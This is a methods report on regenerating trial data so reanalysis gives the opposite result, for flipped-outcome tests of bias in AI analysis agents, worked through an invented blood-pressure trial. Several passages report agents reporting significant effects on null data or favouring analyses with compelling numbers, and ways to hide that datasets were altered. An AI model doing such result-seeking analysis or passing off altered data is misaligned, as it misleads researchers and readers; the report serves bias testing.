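# Regenerating raw data so that reanalysis gives the opposite result

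## Why the data must change and not only the reported result

A flipped-outcome test measures whether the direction of a study's finding changes how critically readers judge it. The experimenter prepares two versions of one study, with the same research question, methods and sample but opposite findings. In one version a drug keeps patients out of hospital, and in the other it puts more of them there. Some readers get the first version and others the second, and the experimenter compares how hard the two groups look for faults. The methods are equally sound in both versions, so readers who apply a single standard should rate the two versions about equally and raise about as many objections to each, unless one finding is so improbable beforehand that extra doubt is rational.

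Since the 1970s, psychologists have used altered manuscripts to test whether people are less critical of results that fit their expectations. People now want to test the same thing in AI agents, which they use to analyse datasets and check papers. These agents are language models that can open files, write and run code, and act on the output. An agent with the original data can recompute the result in seconds and find that it doesn't match an altered manuscript. The experimenter therefore has to rebuild the data so that a sound analysis gives the opposite effect, which produces a reversed dataset.

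### Altered manuscripts and human readers

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding preschool children for solving puzzles reduces their interest once the rewards stop, which behaviourists then denied. Mahoney randomly assigned reviewers to five versions, two of which had the same introduction and methods but opposite results. To produce the results that contradicted behaviourism, he swapped both the labels and the data of two curves, so that the rewarded children changed places with children who had only kept access to the toys. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methodology 4.2 on average when the results favoured behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not.

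A typing error gave Mahoney a neater measure than the ratings. In both versions of the manuscript, the methods section described eight children divided at random into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables had data for twelve. The error was pointed out by 25% of the reviewers with welcome results and 71.4% of those with unwelcome results. These groups are small (the percentages correspond to 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14), so the size of the gap is uncertain. But because the error was the same in both versions, only chance or the direction of the findings could explain the difference in who noticed it. Reviewers also barely agreed with one another about the methodology (a correlation of 0.03, where they had predicted 0.69), so a single pair of reviews would have been worthless as evidence, and the test has to use averages over many readings.

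Medical reviewers have shown the same habit. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals assess a randomized trial with either a positive finding or no difference. The reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive one. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later experiment that found a real but not huge preference for positive results. If the effect is modest, a small defect in the materials can easily outweigh it.

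In both experiments the welcome finding was also the "positive" one, so readers may have been responding to either quality. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes at length a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper that avoided this problem by recruiting 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two fictitious studies, one in which the death penalty deterred murder and one in which it did not. For half the students, the experimenters swapped the research methods between the two findings. Both groups rated the study that supported their own view higher, whichever method it used.

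Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got similar ratings. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of capital punishment rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 3.24 points higher than that of the opposing study, and opponents rated it 2.81 points lower. Guess and Coppock reject the 1979 paper's more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence drives the camps further apart. The original had no control condition, and when they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, both camps moved towards the evidence, so a reader can rate a study poorly and still learn from it. A flipped-outcome test relies only on the finding about ratings, which has held up.

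Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, told some participants to be objective and unbiased, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have made the same evaluations "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue" (quoted in Stafford, 2017, *How to overcome bias*). The second instruction corrected the bias more than the first. According to Stafford, it removed the bias altogether and the first had no effect. Participants given the second instruction were running a flipped-outcome test in their imagination. An experimenter who gives two real documents to separate readers can run the same test without relying on anyone's imagination or candour.

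All these people had only text, with at most some tables and a figure. One of Mahoney's reviewers worked through an analysis of variance by hand from the printed numbers. Since Mahoney had swapped the data along with the labels, the sums should have been consistent in either version, and the reviewer could check little else. Many experiments on language models also provide only text. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the wording of four human studies, and Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, flipped short cues attached to moral dilemmas. Changing the words was enough in both cases because neither group gave the models a dataset to reanalyze.

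Changing only the reported result is not enough when an agent can reanalyze the data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) placed agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could inspect the files, write and run code, fit models and do robustness checks.

### A trial to work with

The rest of this report uses an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug as its example. The trial randomly assigns 2,000 patients, 1,000 to the drug and 1,000 to a control group.

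| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |
| Admissions, under 65 | 35 of 500 (7%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Admissions, 65 and over | 65 of 500 (13%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Mean blood pressure at the end (standard deviation 15) | 144 | 138 |
| Dropout | 80 (8%) | 50 (5%) |

Hospital records cover everyone, so the admission counts are complete. Patients who drop out have no final blood-pressure reading.

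The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analyst sets out to estimate. For admissions it could be the risk difference:

risk in treated − risk in control = 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04,

or four fewer admissions per hundred patients. It could equally be the risk ratio (0.6), or, for the other outcome, the difference in mean blood pressure (−6). "The opposite result" has no definite meaning until someone names the estimand.

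A *covariate* is a recorded characteristic other than the treatment and the outcome. Here the covariate is age, and older patients in either arm are about twice as likely to need admission. Age does not bias the comparison because of *randomization*, which means that chance alone decides who gets the drug. The arms therefore differ in age and every other characteristic only by luck. The *propensity score*, a patient's probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates, is 0.5 for both young and old patients.

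Suppose doctors had chosen who got the drug and had favoured older patients, so that 900 of the treated are 65 or over, against 100 of the controls. The propensity score is then 0.1 for patients under 65 and 0.9 for the rest. The risks in each age group stay as they are in the table. The treated group has 4 admissions among its 100 younger patients and 72 among its 900 older ones, 76 in all. The control group also has 76, with 63 among its younger patients and 13 among its older ones. The drug works as well as before in both age groups, but the crude comparison shows no effect. Age has become a *confounder*, a covariate that influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. An analyst who compares patients within each age group recovers differences of −3 and −5 percentage points, which average to −4 because the age groups are equal in size.

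### Behind an edited table

Suppose an experimenter wants a version of the trial in which the drug does harm, and takes the shortcut of opening the manuscript and swapping two numbers. Admissions are now 6% in control and 10% in treated, a risk difference of +4 points. The data file and the analysis script stay as they were. An agent whose task is to review the study might proceed like this:

1. It reads the manuscript and notes the main result, +4 points.
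2. It loads the data file and counts admissions: 100 of 1,000 in control, 60 of 1,000 in treated.
3. It runs the script, which prints −4.0 points with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to −1.6.
4. The two results have opposite signs, so it looks for a reason. Perhaps the code for the arms runs backwards, or the file is out of date, or the script lacks a filter that the manuscript mentions. Each possibility costs another check.
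5. It finds no reason, reports that the central claim contradicts the study's own data, and rates the study down.

With the unaltered manuscript the agent has no cause to go past step 3, because the numbers match.

Any competent agent would have scrutinized the harmful finding more, whatever it expected of the drug, and would have been right to do so. But on the experimenter's scoresheet, the extra commands, extra objections and lower rating look just like bias. One way to demonstrate bias, in MacCoun's list, is to show that a judge relies on a cue more than some accepted standard allows. The direction of a finding is such a cue when the question is whether the methods are sound, but every reviewer ought to use a clash between a table and its underlying data. The edit changes both cues together, so repeating the runs cannot separate their effects. Mahoney's typing error helped him because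 it was in both versions, whereas a contradiction in only one version ruins the comparison.

Changing only the reported result can also hide a real bias. If the edited version has the welcome finding, that finding deserves extra scrutiny because it doesn't match the data, and an agent that is harsher on unwelcome results may then look even-handed. So the experimenter cannot treat the measured difference as either an upper or a lower limit on the bias.

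Changing only part of the materials mostly moves the contradiction somewhere else. If an experimenter changes the headline figures but forgets the age table, the table still lists 35 and 65 control admissions, which add up to 100, beside a stated total of 60. The agent can see this without running any code. Rigging the script to print the desired sign also fails, because the agent can read the script, and a line that silently recodes the arms is about the most suspicious thing it could find there. Withholding the data removes the contradiction, but it puts the agent back in the position of Mahoney's reviewers, and the experimenter learns nothing about how the agent conducts an analysis.

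### What has to agree

The data, the code's output, the tables, the figures and the text must all agree. Rows in minor tables, such as those on subgroups and dropout, must add up to the headline totals. The text includes the abstract and discussion, where a word like "reduced" can be left over from the original, as well as script comments, file names and any saved output. The safest order is to build the data, run the script on them, make the tables and figures from its output, and write the text last.

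The output of the code is the hardest of the five, because the agent chooses the code. It may ignore the supplied script, adjust for age, report an odds ratio or leave out patients with missing readings. A complete set of these choices (sample, covariates, model) is a *specification*, and the reversed effect has to appear under every sound specification.

The change must therefore be made to the *data-generating process*, the set of probability rules that produce covariates, treatment, outcomes and missing values. In the invented trial, a patient is under 65 with probability one half and is assigned to an arm by a coin flip. The probability of admission is 7% or 13% in the control arm, depending on age, and 4% or 8% in the treated arm. Final blood pressure varies around 144 or 138, and the patient drops out with probability 8% or 5%. If the rules for the outcomes are changed and new patients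 are drawn, any sound analysis of the new file will tend towards the new effect without anyone editing a table.

The reanalysis must be sound, because an unsound one can reverse the result without any change to the data. Yang wrote a data-generating process for 20,000 synthetic health records in which an exposure raises the risk of throat cancer. Adjusting for demographic variables and for clinical confounders from before the exposure recovers an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adjusting for follow-up visits and medication recorded after the exposure shrinks the estimate, and a propensity-score analysis that includes these later variables can even make the exposure look protective. Anyone who builds a reversed dataset therefore has to know which specifications are sound for it. Otherwise, a disagreement between agent and manuscript may again result from flawed materials.

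Even a consistent reversed version can differ from the original in origin as well as direction. If one version rests on real hospital records and the other on simulation output, an agent may notice that one file is oddly smooth. Any feature that reveals a dataset as manufactured or altered is a *giveaway artifact*. The remedy is to rebuild the original data by the same procedure, keeping the original effect, and to compare the reversed dataset with this *regenerated original*. Any traces the procedure leaves should then appear in both files, as the eight children did across Mahoney's manuscripts.

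## Choosing the size of the reversed effect and what must change with it

The invented drug cuts hospital admissions from 10% to 6%. To reverse that result, an experimenter has to decide how many of the 1,000 treated patients are admitted instead, and the number depends on how the effect is measured. If the control arm stays at 10%, there are three possible figures. Reversing the risk difference from −4 to +4 percentage points gives 14% of treated patients admitted. Inverting the risk ratio from 0.6 to 1/0.6 gives 16.7%. The odds ratio compares the odds of admission in the two arms, where odds are a risk divided by one minus that risk. It is (0.06/0.94) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 0.57, and inverting it gives 16.2%. The experimenter could also exchange the arms, so that 6% of controls and 10% of treated patients are admitted.

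| Version | Control | Treated | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | z | Odds in favour of an effect, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 6% | −4.0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 3.3 | 56 to 1 |
| Risk difference reversed | 10% | 14% | +4.0 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 2.8 | 12 to 1 |
| Odds ratio inverted | 10% | 16.2% | +6.2 | 1.62 | 1.74 | 4.1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Risk ratio inverted | 10% | 16.7% | +6.7 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 4.4 | 3,000 to 1 |
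| Arms exchanged | 6% | 10% | +4.0 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 3.3 | 56 to 1 |

These figures are close to real ones. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) use published data on blood-pressure drugs and stroke to calculate a risk difference of −4.5 percentage points, a risk ratio of 0.6 and an odds ratio of 0.57. They also cite two studies in which the choice of scale changed how willing physicians were to treat. Both versions of a manuscript should therefore report the effect on the same scale.

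The risk ratio is ambiguous in another way, because it depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If the analyst counts patients who stay out of hospital instead of those admitted, the risk difference changes sign and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, but the risk ratio does not, as *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) points out. In the trial, the risk ratio for staying out of hospital is 0.94/0.90 = 1.04. Inverting it gives 13.8% admissions in the treated arm, whereas inverting the risk ratio for admission gives 16.7%.

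Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, defend an old proposal to count events when a treatment lowers risk and non-events when it raises risk. The resulting measure, the switch relative risk, is −0.4 for the invented drug, which prevents 40% of admissions. If the sign is reversed, the drug hospitalizes 40% of the patients who would otherwise have stayed out of hospital, and the treated risk becomes 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 46%. The measure may work well for carrying an effect from one group of patients to another, but nobody would accept that trial as the mirror image of the original, because there are nine times as many patients to harm as to save.

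### Magnitude and strength of evidence

The z column divides the risk difference by its standard error, which for two arms of n patients with risks p₀ and p₁ is

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

For the original, this gives 0.04/0.0121 = 3.3. The version with 14% has the same four-point difference but gives 0.04/0.0145 = 2.8, because p(1 − p), and with it the standard error, grows as a risk moves towards one half.

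A z of 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the drug did nothing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) converts p-values into an upper limit on how strongly the data could favour an effect over no effect. The limit is about 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05 and 14 to 1 at p = 0.005. The last column of the table uses the same formula, 1/(−e·p·ln p). Reversing the risk difference cuts the limit from 56 to 12, and inverting the risk ratio raises it to about 3,000. An agent that doubts the 14% version more than the original, or the 16.7% version less, may just be reading the evidence correctly.

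The weaker version also gives an agent more to object to. In the original, the drug's benefit is statistically significant (z beyond 1.96) in each age group, with z of 2.1 for patients under 65 and 2.6 for the rest. If the experimenter reverses the risk difference within each group, the treated risks become 10% and 18%, and z drops to 1.7 and 2.2. An agent can then correctly object that the harm is not significant in younger patients. Agents run many such checks. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), 20 runs of Claude Code on a question about immigration produced 1,058 estimates, about 53 per run, and 20 runs of Codex produced 359, about 18 per run.

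Significance can also affect which analysis an agent reports. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran agents on subsamples of the same data and recorded how often each agent chose its original analysis again. Asked for the most statistically compelling result on data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification throughout. So at least some agents will treat a z of 2.8 and a z of 3.3 differently, regardless of the effect's direction.

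The experimenter can match the magnitude of the effect and accept unequal evidence, which makes sense if the agent's task is to say how much a finding matters to patients. If the test is of how hard the agent scrutinizes a study, it is better to match the strength of evidence, because a difference in strength is a legitimate reason for more or less doubt. With the control arm at 10%, 149 admissions among the treated give a z of 3.3. The risk difference is +4.9 points and the risk ratio is 1.49, so neither mirrors the original.

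Changing the sample size can match both. The 14% version reaches the original z with 1,437 patients per arm, and the 16.7% version reaches it with 563. But sample size is one of the first things a reviewer looks at, and a larger trial deserves more trust for other reasons too.

This problem mostly disappears with a continuous outcome. Changing a difference in blood pressure from −6 to +6 leaves the standard deviation at 15, so the effect keeps both its magnitude and its strength. Adjusting the noise is useful only if the experimenter wants an effect of a different size. An effect of +3 at the original strength needs a standard deviation of 7.5, which would make the patients look oddly uniform.

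Exchanging the arms matches the original in risk difference, risk ratio, odds ratio and strength of evidence, and it keeps the total at 160 admissions. However, it changes the control risk to 6%, and that risk depends on the patients rather than the drug. If the methods section justifies the sample size by assuming that 10% of controls will need admission, only the exchanged version conflicts with that assumption. Exchange is the best default when nothing in the materials constrains the control risk. Otherwise, the version with 149 admissions is safer.

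These calculations use expected counts. If the experimenter draws admissions at random from the new probabilities, z will land about 1 above or below its target, which is more than the difference between 2.8 and 3.3. The experimenter can address this by fixing the counts or averaging over many generated datasets.

### Floors and ceilings

Some reversals are impossible. Suppose 80% of controls and 48% of treated patients relapse after some other therapy. Reversing the risk difference would require 112% of the treated to relapse, and inverting the risk ratio 133%. Inverting the odds ratio gives 94.5%. Huitfeldt and colleagues write each scale as a formula that turns a control risk into a treated risk. For the odds ratio that formula is

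treated risk = (odds in control × OR) / (1 + odds in control × OR),

which stays between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs. The switch relative risk stays in range as well, but the risk difference and risk ratio may not. The floor causes the same trouble when the original finding is harmful. If an exposure raises a risk from 2% to 5%, the reversed difference needs a risk of −1%. A subgroup can reach a limit while the average still looks comfortable, so the experimenter has to do the sum for each one.

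Rating scales have limits too. If pain on a scale from 0 to 10 averages 8 in controls and 5 in treated patients, a full reversal would require treated patients to average 11, which is above the maximum. Even a target of 9 puts many patients at 10, which reduces the spread, changes z and leaves a skewed histogram. Swapping the two arms' data avoids these problems because both sets of values were already possible.

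### Why two odds ratios can both be right

An analyst can calculate a *marginal* odds ratio from the whole sample or a *conditional* one that compares patients with the same covariate values. The two can differ even in a randomized trial with no confounding.

Colnet and colleagues call a measure *collapsible* if the effect in the whole population is a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups, with positive weights that add up to 1. The risk difference is collapsible, since half of −3 plus half of −5 is −4. The risk ratio is also collapsible if each age group is weighted by its share of the control admissions, since 0.35 × 4/7 + 0.65 × 8/13 = 0.6. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) show in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* that no general weights of this kind exist for the odds ratio.

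A worked example in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) has two groups of patients. Treatment raises the odds of the outcome from 1 to 5 in one group and from 10 to 50 in the other, so the conditional odds ratio is 5 in both. The average risk across the two groups is 70.5% without treatment and 90.7% with it, which gives a marginal odds ratio of 4.1. The difference between the conditional and marginal odds ratios grows as the groups' untreated risks move apart, according to *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022).

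This complicates a reversal. Suppose the experimenter changes the conditional odds ratio in that example from 5 to 1/5 and keeps the untreated risks. The treated risks become 16.7% and 66.7%, or 41.7% on average, and the marginal odds ratio becomes 0.30, whereas the inverse of the original 4.1 is 0.24. A manuscript that simply inverted both original odds ratios would report 0.24 for the unadjusted analysis, which would not match its data. Exchanging the arms instead inverts both odds ratios exactly.

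In the invented trial, adjusting for age barely changes the odds ratio, which is 0.574 before and 0.572 after. The difference can be large when covariates predict the outcome strongly. In *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies*, Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025) use a scenario in which the treatment coefficient in a logistic model is −2, a conditional odds ratio of 0.14. The marginal risk ratio is 0.35 and the marginal risk difference is −2.5 percentage points. Someone who reversed that study by changing −2 to +2 would still have to work out how the risks changed.

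An agent that sees an odds ratio change after adjustment may also report confounding where none exists, a mistake that *Rothman diagrams* (2023) describes as common among students. This mistake doesn't matter if agents are equally likely to make it in both versions. Non-collapsibility cannot turn harm into benefit, because a treatment that raises the risk in every group of a randomized trial also raises the average risk. The experimenter mainly needs to label each odds ratio as adjusted or unadjusted and compute it from the new data.

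### Admissions are not the only column

The drug in the invented trial is meant to work by lowering blood pressure, so the data contain a causal chain:

```
drug → blood pressure → admission
drug → other effects of the drug → admission
age  → admission
```

Suppose each unit of blood pressure adds half a percentage point to the risk of admission, and the drug lowers pressure by 6 units. This prevents 3 admissions per hundred patients. The drug's other effects prevent 1 more, for a total of 4.

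If we reverse only admissions, the treated patients' admission rate is 4 points higher, but their blood pressure is still 6 lower, which should prevent 3 admissions per hundred. The drug's other effects must then cause 7 per hundred, because −3 + 7 = 4. An agent that adjusts for blood pressure will find this large harm with nothing in the data to explain it, and will reasonably suspect a coding error. In the original data, the same adjustment leaves an unremarkable benefit of 1 point.

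There are three ways to repair the chain:

- The drug raises blood pressure by 6, and the other effects cause 1 admission per hundred. The sums work (3 + 1 = 4), but a blood-pressure drug that raises blood pressure may be hard to believe, a difficulty that a later section takes up.
- The drug still lowers pressure, but lower pressure now leads to *more* admissions. That relation would also have to hold among the controls, who never took the drug, and it contradicts ordinary medicine.
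- The drug lowers pressure and harms patients in some other way, for example by damaging the kidneys. This is believable if the data include a column for kidney damage that accounts for the 7 points. The two versions then differ in mechanism as well as direction.

The first repair is closest to a pure change of direction, but the third is better when the first would be hard to believe. Exchanging the arms produces the first repair automatically, with average pressures of 144 in treated patients and 138 in controls. However, if everyone started the trial at about 150, the controls have now improved by 12 without treatment, which is odd.

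Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show how an agent may react to a partial reversal. They altered datasets of gene activity in single cells, changing only the quantity that answered the question. In one file they moved the activity of the gene RHO from the retina's rod cells to its cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, decided that the cell labels were right and that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. The agent had a strong prior belief, but its diagnosis was also close to correct, because the RHO column had been altered.

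Zhang and Li applied each edit to every stored copy of the measurements and dropped precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original pattern. Likewise, if the trial's file includes a column for the change in blood pressure since the start, or a yes/no column for reaching a target pressure, the experimenter has to recalculate any such column.

### Doses, subgroups and facts about the design

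A crude reversal can produce the intended average but get the pattern across doses or age groups backwards. Suppose half of the treated patients took a low dose and had a 7% risk of admission, while the other half took a high dose and had a 5% risk. To raise the average from 6% to 14%, an experimenter might add 8 percentage points to every treated patient's risk. This gives 15% on the low dose and 13% on the high dose, so the drug is harmful but less so in larger amounts. A coherent reversal gives 13% and 15%. Similarly, adding 8 points to each age group makes the harm 5 points for patients under 65 and 3 for older patients, whereas the original benefits were 3 and 5.

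Each secondary outcome needs its own decision. Outcomes that share a cause with the main one, such as strokes or days in hospital, should normally reverse with it. Any composite, such as "admission or death", has to follow from its parts. Side effects unrelated to the drug's benefit, such as a cough, can stay as they are, but dizziness from low blood pressure has to change if the drug no longer lowers blood pressure. Dropout may have to reverse too.

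Some design details make sense for only one direction of effect. If a monitoring committee stopped the trial early for benefit, the reversed manuscript can't keep that statement. If it is changed to "stopped early for harm", the date and the number of patients should change too, because committees often stop for harm on weaker evidence. A planned one-sided test for benefit is a bigger problem, because the original result passes it easily but the exchanged version gives a p-value of 0.9995. An extension in which controls later received the drug, or a title that refers to a reduction, also fits only one direction. The cleanest solution is to remove such details from both versions or to choose a study without them.

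### Null results and smaller reversals

A less ambitious target is a *null result*, in which the drug makes no difference. Both arms have a 10% risk, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2.6 to +2.6 points. This interval is nearly as narrow as the original and excludes the original 4-point benefit. The control risk doesn't change, and the effect can't reach a floor or ceiling. Many readers will also find an ineffective drug easier to believe than a harmful one.

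The drawback is that the comparison is now between a significant result and a non-significant one, and people treat those differently for reasons unrelated to direction. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of studies whose main estimate was either large or close to zero. In one, a grant to students raised graduation rates by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both cases. The economists thought null results were 14 percentage points less likely to be published and rated their quality 0.37 standard deviations lower. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers judged the null results far less precise, even though they were shown the standard errors. The gap in quality ratings was larger when the descriptions gave p-values instead of standard errors.

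Null data can change an agent's work even more. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant effect between 54% and 98% of the time. The request encouraged them to search for one, so a neutral instruction might lead to fewer such reports. Still, an experimenter who compares a null version with the original may be measuring the agent's tendency to look for significant results.

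Null versions have the practical advantage that they can pass as ordinary data. In two of their synthetic genetics problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the genotypes or the measured traits to remove the signal. The Claude agents fitted a model and reported a null estimate, never flagging that the data no longer supported an answer.

Even a null total effect has to be consistent with the intermediate columns. Yang built a second medical dataset in which the exposure has no effect, and had to change the role of the follow-up variables to match. Adjusting for later visits and medication is a mistake in both datasets, but it hides a real harm in the first and creates a false harm in the second. In the first dataset, the mistake therefore tempts agents who believe the exposure is safe, and in the second, those who believe it is harmful. Conclusions in the null dataset still varied with how the exposure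 was described, though less than in the first.

Sometimes an innocent-looking model makes a null effect impossible. Evans and Didelez (2023), in *Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models*, describe a case known as the g-null paradox. Adapted to the trial, let a be the dose, let the probability that blood pressure is under control follow an S-shaped logistic curve in a, and let the average outcome depend linearly on the dose and on whether pressure is under control:

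average outcome at dose a = β₀ + β₁a + β₂ · logistic(θ₀ + θ₁a).

For the dose to have no total effect, the straight line β₁a must cancel the curve at every dose. This is easy to arrange with two doses, but with four or more it is possible only if β₁ is zero and either the dose does not affect blood pressure or blood pressure does not affect the outcome. The experimenter then has to give up either the causal chain or the null result. Evans and Didelez avoid the problem by fixing the total effect first and building the other relations around it.

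A smaller effect of opposite sign is a compromise when the full reversal would be too hard to believe. In the trial, 12% of treated patients might be admitted, compared with 10% of controls. With 1,000 patients per arm, z is only 1.4, so an agent that judges by statistical significance will treat the result as null. Matching the statistical strength of the original result would take about 5,300 patients per arm.

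If the budget allows, the experimenter can add a null version as a third condition alongside the original and the full reversal. An agent that judges the null version more harshly but treats the other two alike is responding to significance. If it is harsher only on the reversed version, it is responding to the direction of the effect, provided the original and reversed effects are equally strong and the reversed finding was not much less likely to begin with.

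## Transforming existing rows: swapped labels, shifted outcomes and permutation within strata

An experimenter who has chosen a reversed effect can often produce it by editing one column of the original file. The other columns keep their real correlations, missing values and odd values, which are hard to imitate. Either the treatment or the outcome can be edited, and a yes/no outcome has to be edited differently from a measurement such as blood pressure.

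### Swapping the treatment labels

The simplest edit replaces each patient's treatment indicator T (1 for the drug, 0 for control) with 1 − T. In the invented trial, the 1,000 patients who took the drug are relabelled as controls. This produces the version with exchanged arms, in which 6% of controls and 10% of treated patients go into hospital.

The reversal is exact in almost every specification. Suppose an analyst fits the linear model

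Y = a + bT + cX,

where X stands for the covariates. Written with the new label T′ = 1 − T, the same model is

Y = (a + b) − bT′ + cX.

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the effect but leaves its standard error and p-value, the covariate coefficients and the residuals unchanged. The same holds for logistic models, so odds ratios invert with or without adjustment. An agent that runs fifty such specifications on the swapped file will get every original estimate reversed.

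The exceptions are analyses that treat the two arms differently. One common estimand is the effect on the treated, the average effect among people who received the treatment. In the version of the trial where doctors favoured older patients, 90% of the treated are 65 or over, so this effect is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.8 percentage points. After a swap, 90% of the treated are under 65, so the effect is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = +3.2 percentage points.

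A swap also reverses every other difference between the arms. In a randomized trial with equal arms, reversing chance imbalances is harmless, because randomization was just as likely to produce the swapped assignment as the original. But if the trial assigned two patients to the drug for every control, the swapped file has two controls for every treated patient, which contradicts the methods section. Dropout becomes 5% in the control arm and 8% in the treated arm, which is plausible for a harmful drug. If only treated patients had their pills counted, the new controls have pill counts and the new treated patients have none. The experimenter can copy each count to a similar patient in the other arm, but this weakens any link between taking the pills and staying well.

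An agent may also be able to recover the original labels from other columns, such as drug-kit numbers or clinic visits that only one arm made. Physicists face the same problem in *blind analysis*, in which they hide a result from themselves until they have fixed their methods. The STAR collaboration compared collisions of two kinds of atomic nuclei without telling its analysts which was which. According to *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019), the collaboration had to hide not only the kind of nucleus but also event and run numbers, timestamps and several detector hit rates. Only two experts, who took no part in the blind analysis, knew how the runs had been mixed.

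Swapping only some of the labels gives a smaller effect. If the experimenter swaps a random share f of the labels in a trial with equal arms, the expected effect is (1 − 2f) times the original. Swapping a quarter of them changes the risk difference from −4 to −2 points, swapping half removes it, and swapping three quarters gives +2, with 9% of treated patients and 7% of controls in hospital. In *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023) describe the same method for polarized particle beams, where flipping the recorded polarization of some events dilutes any asymmetry and barely affects most of the analysis work. They warn that someone might be able to guess the true polarization from timing information. In the trial, pill counts could similarly reveal the true labels.

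Label swapping mostly fails in observational data, where treated and untreated people differ for good reasons. Suppose doctors prescribed a blood-pressure drug to people whose pressure averaged 160 and not to people whose pressure averaged 125. After a swap, they appear to have treated the people with normal pressure and withheld the drug from those with high pressure. An agent will see this in the first table that compares the groups.

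Matching is a partial remedy. The experimenter pairs each treated person with an untreated person who has similar covariates, and swaps labels only within pairs. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 pairs. In 800 pairs neither person has the outcome, in 100 both do, in 70 only the treated person does, and in 30 only the control does. Swapping the labels in every pair changes the treated-only count from 70 to 30 and the control-only count from 30 to 70, and leaves each group's covariates roughly as they were.

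However, matching can leave most patients unmatched. The version of the trial where doctors favoured older patients has only 100 younger treated patients and 100 older controls, so matching on age gives 200 pairs and leaves 1,600 patients unmatched. If these patients stay in the file with their old labels, the average effect across the two age groups is only about +0.4 points. If the experimenter drops them from both versions, the study shrinks to 400 people.

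### Shifting the outcomes

For a continuous outcome, the experimenter can leave the labels alone and move the outcomes. Suppose the drug changes every patient's blood pressure by the same amount δ, here −6. A treated patient with a reading of Y would then have had Y − δ without the drug. A drug with the opposite effect would have added another −δ, for a reading of Y − 2δ. The rule for the whole file is

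Y′ = Y − 2δT,

so treated patients gain 12 points and controls keep their readings.

This raises the average of the whole sample. To prevent that, the experimenter can centre the shift on p, the share of patients who are treated:

Y′ = Y − 2δ(T − p).

In the trial, half the patients are treated (p = 1/2), so treated patients gain 6 points and controls lose 6. If only a quarter were treated, treated patients would gain 9 points and controls would lose 3.

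| Mean blood pressure | Control | Treated | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 | 138 | 141 |
| Only treated patients shifted | 144 | 150 | 147 |
| Centred shift | 138 | 144 | 141 |

If everyone started the trial at about 150, the uncentred version looks more natural, because controls improve by 6 points, as they did in the original, and treated patients end where they began. The centred version is better when the overall mean has to match another source, such as the methods section or published statistics for the same patients.

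Neither version changes the difference in outcome between any two patients in the same arm. A treated patient who was 40 points above the arm's average is still 40 points above it. Each arm therefore keeps its outliers, skewness, correlations with covariates and standard deviation of 15.

Shifting outcomes can turn whole numbers into decimals. If the estimated effect is −6.3, reversing it means adding 12.6 to each treated patient's reading, so all their readings end in .6 while the controls' readings are whole numbers. Adding 13 points to a random 60% of treated patients and 12 to the rest gives the right average without the decimals. Scales with a floor or ceiling are harder. If treated patients spend half a day less in hospital on average, adding a day to each of their stays reverses the effect but leaves nobody in that arm with zero days, although most patients never went into hospital.

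For outcomes such as hospital costs, where the spread grows with the average, multiplying works better than adding. If treated patients cost 0.8 times as much as controls, multiplying their costs by 1/0.8², or about 1.56, changes the ratio to 1.25 and leaves patients with no costs at zero.

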